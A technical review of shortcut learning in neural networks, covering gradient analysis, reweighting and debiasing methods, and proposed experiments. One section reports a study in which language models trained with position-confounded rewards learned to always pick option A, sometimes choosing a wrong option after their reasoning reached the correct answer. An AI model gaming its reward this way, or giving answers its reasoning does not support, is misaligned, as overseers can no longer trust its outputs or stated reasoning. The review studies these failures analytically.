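Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The three correct answers each get an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four earn 1 or all four earn 0, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

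If a shortcut has no exceptions in the training data, the network can stop learning the task once it always follows the shortcut, because every answer then earns full reward and there is no signal to learn from. Until then, groups of answers with mixed rewards still provide a signal, but that signal can strengthen the shortcut as easily as the rule.

Counterexamples help less here than in supervised training. A network that always follows the shortcut gets every answer to a counterexample wrong, so those groups give no signal either. Suppose the two-input model has two possible answers and picks the shortcut's answer with probability p. The average reward is rp + (1 − r)(1 − p), which rises with p whenever r is above 0.5, so p heads towards 1 and there is no balance point like log(r/(1 − r)).

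Without the division by the standard deviation, the average push on the rule is p(1 − p) for any r. The table shows how this push shrinks, along with the share of eight-answer groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

| Probability of following the shortcut | Groups with mixed rewards | Push on rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.0010 |

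In supervised training at r = 0.95, the push on the rule would settle at 0.095 instead. Dividing by the standard deviation slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In practice, deliberate exploration or a penalty for moving too far from the original model can keep p below 1. The network may also have learned enough of the rule before reinforcement learning to get some counterexamples right.

### Rewards confounded with answer position

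In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested a shortcut that had no exceptions in the biased training set. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained language models on 1,266 of them with GRPO. In the biased set, the correct answer was always option A. They shuffled the options in the control set and in the 135 test questions.

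Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after unbiased training. After biased training, it scored 26% and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their accuracy under the same biased rewards. A model that can already solve most problems earns nearly full reward from the start, so it has few groups with mixed rewards to push it towards option A. This could explain the difference, but Mishra and colleagues didn't report how often rewards within a group were equal.

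After biased training, some models could still solve the problems but used the shortcut to choose an option. In 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses, the written reasoning reached the correct number but the model selected a wrong option, compared with none after unbiased training. A second language model, used as a judge, put the rate after biased training at 66%. The exact rate is uncertain because the two measures differ, but both rose sharply.

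The training schedule may have made this more likely. In its first stage, the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so they could learn to choose A before written reasoning could affect the reward.

The researchers then trained the biased models for 200 more steps on shuffled options. Some recovered quickly, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 general-knowledge questions. If a model almost never tries another option, most groups for questions with a different answer earn no reward, so we would expect slow recovery based on the table above. The evidence is again behavioural, though, and other causes are possible.

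In many applications, the reward comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on human preferences, which can learn its own shortcuts. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) changed superficial features of the preferred answers, such as formatting, and gave less weight to training pairs whose reward margin shifted a lot as a result. This raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Qwen3-4B from 41.3% to 50.0% on a set of hard comparisons. Calculating the weights only once, before training, instead lowered accuracy to 38.5%. The examples that encourage a shortcut therefore seem to depend on what the model has learned so far.

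### Measured gradients

All the experiments described so far infer the training signal from outputs, attention patterns or margins. Huang and colleagues also derived a gradient, but for a simplified network. Two other studies measured gradients during training.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, trained a small Transformer on synthetic programs and compared the gradients for syntax tokens, such as "=" and ";", with those for variable names. The gradients for variable names stayed small early in training, although the loss was high, and then rose suddenly. When the researchers blocked the gradients from syntax tokens, the network learned to track variables sooner.

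They call this gradient starvation, but their explanation differs from the one given earlier. They attribute the small gradient to the network's attention being fixed on syntax tokens, not to the loss already being low. The gradient on a token's attention score is proportional to the attention the token already receives. If two tokens' scores differ by 5, the weaker one gets 0.7% of the attention, and the gradient factor is about 38 times smaller than with equal scores.

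The blocking experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of token compete, but it doesn't show that attention is the reason. The measurements also fit only part of the theory, which predicts that syntax gradients will be much larger than variable gradients early in training. The two were about the same size.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare each training example's gradient with the average gradient on a validation set that follows the true rule. Their method gives less weight to examples whose gradients point in a different direction or come mostly from the final answer rather than the reasoning. It also removes part of the gradient from suspicious examples.

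Across three synthetic tasks, accuracy on examples where the shortcut was wrong rose from 19.4% to 87.9%, though the paper's tuning results list a score of 74.2% for the same settings. The network had only 3.2 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about large pretrained models.

One step of the method is hard to justify. If the cosine between an example's gradient and the validation gradient is below 0.3, the method removes the example gradient's whole component along the validation gradient. This removes a harmful component when the cosine is −0.5, but a helpful one when it is 0.2. The average cosines in the paper are close to zero, so the step probably affects most examples, and it discards useful gradient from many of them.

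The validation set may explain much of the gain. In the arithmetic task, the true rule is whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is whether the first is at least 5. The shortcut sets the label for 70% of the training examples, and the true rule sets it for the rest. If the numbers are random digits, the shortcut matches 92.5% of the training labels and the true rule only 82.5%. As in the noisy version of Colored MNIST, a network that fits the training data well should learn the shortcut rather than the true rule, and the 500 validation examples provide the evidence that the shortcut is wrong. Ordinary training with those 500 examples added would be a fairer baseline.

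## Experiments that tell the mechanisms apart

Suppose a network starts out following a shortcut and later classifies new counterexamples correctly. Its accuracy curve would look much the same whatever caused the change. There are at least five candidates:

- Takeover: the shortcut-consistent examples stop contributing, and the counterexamples alone teach the rule. This is Chou and Hoang's saturation hypothesis.
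- Joint growth: both groups keep pushing the network towards the rule until it outweighs the shortcut.
- Overlap: the shortcut is part of the rule, so learning it is a first step.
- Stored rule: the network already computes the rule, and only its output weights change.
- Noise: large or random training steps unsettle the shortcut.

The table gives each mechanism's predictions for five experiments. "Blocking" means that examples consistent with the shortcut still train the shortcut but can no longer change the weights the rule depends on.

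| Route | Block shortcut-consistent examples | Use fresh counterexamples | Raise r for a shortcut unrelated to the rule | Retrain only the last layer, early on | Use full batches and small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Hardly any change | Rule more likely | Can help | Fails | Rule still learned |
| Joint growth | Rule takes about twice as long | Rule more likely | Delays the rule | Fails | Rule still learned |
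| Overlap | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Doesn't help | Fails | Rule still learned |
| Stored rule | Somewhat slower | Little change | Little change | Works | Rule still learned |
| Noise | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Shortcut remains |

The factor of two comes from gradient balance, where each group supplies half of the gradient that trains the rule. Several mechanisms can operate in a network at once, so a mixed result wouldn't be surprising.

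Researchers have already run some of these experiments. Last-layer retraining works well on the standard photograph datasets, which supports the stored rule for pretrained networks. For the noise route, the effect depends on the kind of noise. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that smaller batches reduce reliance on the shortcut but random noise added to the images increases it. Perhaps pixel noise obscures a digit's shape more than its colour because the network can average colour over many pixels.

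### Upweighting a first network's errors

Several methods are designed to give counterexamples more influence when researchers don't know which examples they are. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one network normally, then trains a second with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. Nam and colleagues' *Learning from Failure* also uses two networks, but it trains them at the same time and deliberately makes one more biased.

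Both methods assume that the network learns the shortcut well before the rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumption had little theoretical support. Their theorem supports it for a one-input shortcut and an XOR rule.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and r = 0.9. If the first network follows the shortcut perfectly, its errors are exactly the 1,000 counterexamples. Counting each of them nine times makes the shortcut uninformative.

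Now suppose the first network has learned part of both features, and classifies 90% of shortcut-consistent examples and 30% of counterexamples correctly. It then misclassifies 900 shortcut-consistent examples and 700 counterexamples. Counting these errors nine times lowers r only to 0.71. No weight can bring r below 0.56, because 56% of the errors are shortcut-consistent.

The *Jaccard overlap* measures how well a method finds the counterexamples. It is the number of examples that two sets share, divided by the number that are in at least one of them. The overlap between the errors and the true counterexamples is 1 in the first case and 700/1,900, or 0.37, in the second.

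Qiu and colleagues found this problem on their fixed staircase dataset, which has a 10-term shortcut and a 14-term rule, at r = 0.9. They paused the first network after every epoch and compared the inferred counterexamples with the true ones. Neither *Just Train Twice* nor Yang and colleagues' method, which clusters the network's outputs, ever reached an overlap of 0.5. Both methods worked on parities, where the network learns the shortcut well before the rule.

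The overlap also stayed below 0.5 on the pairs of animal and vehicle photographs. Retraining with the best inferred groups did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the photographs.

Some corrections did considerable damage. The table converts Qiu and colleagues' correlations into accuracy on balanced test data, where guessing scores 50%.

| Training | Staircases | Photographs |
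|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on biased data | 78% | 69% |
| Four automatic corrections | 34% to 64% | 39% to 58% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 81% | 78% |

The correction did worse than guessing, possibly because the first network had already learned some terms of the rule. Its errors are then mostly strings on which those terms point to the wrong label, and a network whose training emphasizes these strings may learn the terms backwards. A reversed shortcut can't be the reason, because it would give 50% accuracy on balanced data.

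Upweighting errors is therefore mainly a test of learning order. If it works, the first network probably relied on the shortcut. But it doesn't show which group of examples a network would have learned the rule from in ordinary training, because more weight on the counterexamples should help under both takeover and joint growth.

### Balancing the groups

If researchers know each example's group, they can balance the groups directly. Fazla and Hashemi compared training that balances only the classes with training that balances the groups. These are the worst-group accuracies:

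| Dataset | Classes balanced | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| Colored MNIST, r = 0.995 | 56.6% | 81.5% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 75.7% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 74.5% |

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* balances the groups only at the start of training, when it uses a small subset, and then gradually adds the rest of the data. For Waterbirds, the subset has 224 images because the smallest of the four groups has only 56.

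The method follows from the paper's theory of a two-layer convolutional network. In that model, a feature of size x grows at each step by an amount proportional to Ax², where A depends on the feature's strength and, for the shortcut, on r. In continuous time this gives

$$x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1-A x_0 t},$$

which explodes at t = 1/(Ax₀). If both features start at the same size but the shortcut's A is twice the rule's, the rule has only doubled by the time the shortcut explodes. A small early advantage therefore matters a great deal, and balanced data at the start can give that advantage to the rule.

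The method's worst-group accuracy was, on average, 2.8 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. These networks did well without first saturating a shortcut, so saturation can't be a general requirement for learning a robust rule.

In Chou and Hoang's tasks, by contrast, two-layer transformers did worst on balanced data. The overlap explanation can account for both results. A lake carries no information about a bird's shape, so a network loses nothing useful when the background stops predicting the label. In the sums, the bias helps the network learn which integers are odd. Chou and Hoang also note that they didn't apply a balancing method to a biased dataset. Subsampling their r = 0.9 training set to equalize the groups would leave about 3,280 sequences, whereas their balanced set had 16,384.

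### Training on top of a fixed shortcut model

A more direct intervention gives the network a shortcut that it doesn't have to learn. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, and Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, developed this method at about the same time:

1. Train a simple model that can see only the suspected shortcut, then freeze it.
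2. Add its output to that of a new network, and train the new network on the loss of the sum.
3. Discard the frozen model and test the new network alone.

With two labels, the residual is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,m_{\text{fixed}}+m_{\text{new}}}}.$$

If the frozen model already classifies an example confidently, the residual is small before the new network learns anything. Inoculation prompting may work similarly, with an instruction in place of the frozen model.

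In the two-input model, the result depends on the frozen model's confidence, although this looks like saturation imposed from outside. The table gives the contributions to the new network's first step at r = 0.95.

| Frozen model's margin | Contribution, shortcut-consistent | Contribution, counterexamples | Push on shortcut | Push on rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no frozen model) | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
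| 2.94 (best fit) | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 5.89 (overconfident) | 0.003 | 0.050 | −0.047 | 0.052 |

With a frozen model that has the best margin, the new network starts training in gradient balance. The gradient does not push it towards the shortcut, and both groups push it equally towards the rule. The push towards the rule is weaker than usual, so we would expect training to be slow. He et al. did find that their models converged slowly, and trained them for 8 epochs instead of 4, or 80 instead of 30.

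The bottom row is closer to true saturation. In that row, the shortcut-consistent examples contribute almost nothing, but the counterexamples push barely harder than before. The push on the rule falls by nearly half, and the new network starts learning the shortcut in reverse.

#### Results on language inference

He et al. trained models on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. When two sentences in a pair share many words, the first often implies the second, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. They tested the models on HANS, a dataset where this shortcut often fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor."

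The table shows results for BERT, a pretrained language model, on HANS pairs that reuse the same words. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its members that the model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that class. A model that always answers "follows" would score about 67 on that class and 0 on the other.

| Training | F1, "follows" | F1, "does not follow" | MultiNLI accuracy |
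|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.2 | 7.8 | 84.5% |
| On top of a word-overlap model | 77.4 | 70.9 | 81.7% |
| On top of a model that sees only the second sentence | 84.7 | 79.8 | 84.3% |

The improvement is large, but the last row makes it harder to interpret. Training on top of a model that sees only one sentence worked best here, even though such a model can't measure word overlap, so some of the gain must have a cause other than correcting for word overlap. On the two other kinds of HANS pair, the word-overlap model gave the better scores for "does not follow", as we would expect. BERT's pretraining may also matter, since a smaller model without it improved much less, from 0.5 to 27.1 on "does not follow".

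He and colleagues got clearer evidence from a controlled test on SNLI, a similar dataset. They added a word to each example that named the correct label in some examples and a random label in the rest. When 90% of the training examples were given the correct word, test accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points with ordinary training, but by at most about 5 with training on top of the second-sentence model. When every training example was given the correct word, all the models did no better than guessing. He and colleagues explain that the new network gets no gradient if the frozen model already predicts the training labels perfectly.

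#### When the correction goes too far

Clark and colleagues found a case that resembles the overconfident row of the table. They added a token to MultiNLI that matched the label 90% of the time in 80% of the examples and was random in the rest. A second token, which the frozen model couldn't see, marked whether the first token was informative or random in each example.

The frozen model could only learn the average, so it followed the first token about 79% of the time, although that token was right only a third of the time on the random examples. The new network had access to the mark and learned to cancel the frozen model's mistake. On the random examples, it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the class that the first token indicated, whereas an unbiased network would assign about 33%.

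Clark and colleagues fixed this by having the network learn how much weight to give the frozen model on each example. The learned weight was about 0 on the random examples and 1.9 on the others, and the average probability rose to 34.5%.

They also compared the method with reweighting, which weights each example by the probability that the frozen model gives to the wrong labels. Reweighting did poorly when the added token matched the label only 3% of the time. Such a token rules out one of the three classes, so the frozen model gave the correct class a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, and the weights were almost equal. Training on top of the frozen model still worked because it corrects the network's predictions rather than just the size of each example's gradient.

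These experiments show that a network can learn more of the rule when a shortcut model has already reduced the residuals of most examples, but they don't show that all of this learning came from the counterexamples. Joint growth predicts the same improvement, and it also explains why an overconfident frozen model can do harm.

### Deleting the examples that the shortcut explains

If the shortcut-consistent examples have stopped contributing, deleting them should make little difference. He et al. ran a similar experiment, but they deleted the examples before training rather than after the network had learned the shortcut. They removed every training example that the shortcut model classified correctly and trained a new network on the rest.

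With the word-overlap model, deletion raised BERT's score on "does not follow" from 7.8 to 66.0 but lowered its score on "follows" from 67.2 to 10.0. BERT had switched from nearly always answering "follows" to nearly always answering "does not follow". Its accuracy on MultiNLI itself fell to 51.7%.

A training set made up only of counterexamples has its own perfect shortcut, the old one reversed. Two smaller models trained on examples that a shortcut model got wrong scored about 27% on MultiNLI, below the 35.4% from always predicting the most common class.

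Deletion worked much better in the SNLI experiment, where He and colleagues removed only the examples with leaked labels. The remaining examples had random labels attached, so neither the shortcut nor its reverse helped predict the correct label. The network trained on them did better than one trained on all the data, although its accuracy fell when few examples were left.

Fazla and Hashemi compared ways to choose training data, including a method that keeps the 10% of examples with the largest errors early in training. This method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 88.1%, compared with 62.2% for a random 10%. On UrbanCars-B, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 51.1% to 28.5%. The drop could be due to a reversed shortcut or to a selection full of unusually difficult images.

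### How to measure each group's contribution

Gradients can help tell the routes apart, but researchers need to multiply each group's mean gradient by the group's share of the examples. In Chou and Hoang's two-layer, two-head transformers at r = 0.9, the counterexamples' mean gradient was 16.8 times as long as that of the shortcut-consistent examples. There were nine times as many shortcut-consistent examples, so the weighted ratio is only about 1.9. Even if these measurements are taken at face value, the shortcut-consistent examples supplied about a third of the two weighted gradients' combined length.

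Length also says nothing about direction. To measure how hard each group pushes towards the rule, take new examples on which the shortcut carries no information and compute

$$A(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i f(x_i).$$

A network that uses only the shortcut has A = 0, because the shortcut raises the margin on half of these examples and lowers it on the other half. In the two-input model, A is simply the rule's weight. The push of each group on the rule is then

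$$-\,r\,\nabla A\cdot G_+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\,(1-r)\,\nabla A\cdot G_-.$$

Takeover predicts that the first quantity is close to zero when the rule starts to grow, whereas joint growth predicts that the two quantities are about equal. Replacing yᵢ with the shortcut's label gives the pushes on the shortcut.

This measure works poorly for rules like parity, because small changes to an untrained network barely affect A. For these rules, a better test compares the gradient on the rule's inputs with the gradient on irrelevant inputs, as Qiu and colleagues do in their first lemma. Chou and Hoang trained with a version of Adam. Optimisers of this kind rescale the gradient, so the calculation should use the step the optimiser would take.

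Averages over runs can hide the difference that matters. In the same transformers, the average cosine between the two groups' gradients at the end of training was −0.08. But it was 0.10 in the 23 successful runs and −0.65 in the seven others, so the average describes neither. Chou and Hoang report the same split for other settings:

| Network | r | Successful runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
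| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.62 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.7 | −0.59 | −0.98 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.81 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.65 |

These values are from the end of training, when the successful networks had usually already learned the rule. Measurements from just before accuracy on counterexamples starts to rise would be better evidence about the cause.

### Four tests of the saturation hypothesis

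Chou and Hoang leave causal interventions to future work. The experiments below would go beyond the current evidence, though existing studies cover parts of some of them.

#### Block one group at a time

Deleting the shortcut-consistent examples can teach a network the reversed shortcut, so a cleaner test would keep them and limit which weights they update. It would train a network until it relies on the shortcut, then let those examples update the shortcut's weights but not the rule's. A second set of runs would restrict the counterexamples in the same way.

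In the two-input model at r = 0.95, blocking either the shortcut-consistent examples or the counterexamples halves the push on the rule, from 0.095 to 0.0475. Joint growth therefore predicts that learning the rule takes about twice as long in both sets of runs. Takeover predicts that blocking the shortcut-consistent examples changes almost nothing and that blocking the counterexamples prevents the model from learning the rule.

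The test is easiest on tasks like Qiu and colleagues', where the rule and the shortcut have separate inputs. Each group's gradient on the rule's weights also includes a part that comes from the shortcut. These parts normally cancel between the two groups, so an experimenter who blocks one group's gradient has to subtract the shortcut's part from the other's. In parity networks, the experimenter can estimate this part from the gradient on irrelevant inputs. Blocking would be much harder in transformers that use the same weights for both features.

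#### Hold the number of counterexamples fixed

In Chou and Hoang's experiments, a higher r also meant fewer counterexamples (about 1,640 at r = 0.9), so the benefit could come from the imbalance or from repeating fewer counterexamples more often.

One could keep the same 1,640 counterexamples throughout and add 1,640 shortcut-consistent sequences for r = 0.5, or 14,760 for r = 0.9. If the success rate no longer depends on r, the imbalance was not the cause. If it still rises with r, one could then train with only 1,640 shortcut-consistent sequences, counting each one nine times. Success in these runs would show that the imbalance itself helps, even without extra variety in the data.

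All the runs should have the same number of training steps. With Chou and Hoang's batch size of 4,096, a pass through 16,400 sequences takes about four steps, whereas a pass through 3,280 takes only one.

#### Refresh one group at a time

When Qiu and colleagues switched from fresh data to fixed datasets, they changed both the counterexamples and the shortcut-consistent examples at once. Refreshing only the counterexamples would show whether memorising them was the obstacle. If it was, refreshing them should help nearly as much as refreshing everything, and refreshing only the shortcut-consistent examples should help little.

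In Chou and Hoang's tasks, fresh data could instead slow the learning of the rule, because repeating a small dataset can speed up the learning of parities. Fresh data would be easy to supply, since there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five integers from 0 to 19. If two-layer networks stopped learning the rule when only the shortcut-consistent sequences were fresh, then repeating those sequences would be part of the reason the networks learn it.

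#### Use a shortcut outside the rule

Studies of shortcuts that share no inputs with the rule have used feedforward networks. To run the same test on Chou and Hoang's transformers, one could add a sixth token that predicts the label with probability r but doesn't count towards the sum.

If the shortcut is the parity of an extra integer token, that token can still teach the network which integers are odd. A marker with no numerical meaning, such as one of two new symbols, would not. A high r could help with the extra integer under either overlap or saturation, but with the marker only under saturation.

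Success with the marker would be inconclusive, because any shortcut might help just by enlarging the output layer. One test would be to enlarge the output layer by hand before training on balanced data. If that alone raised the success rate, networks would need neither a saturated shortcut nor one that overlaps with the rule.
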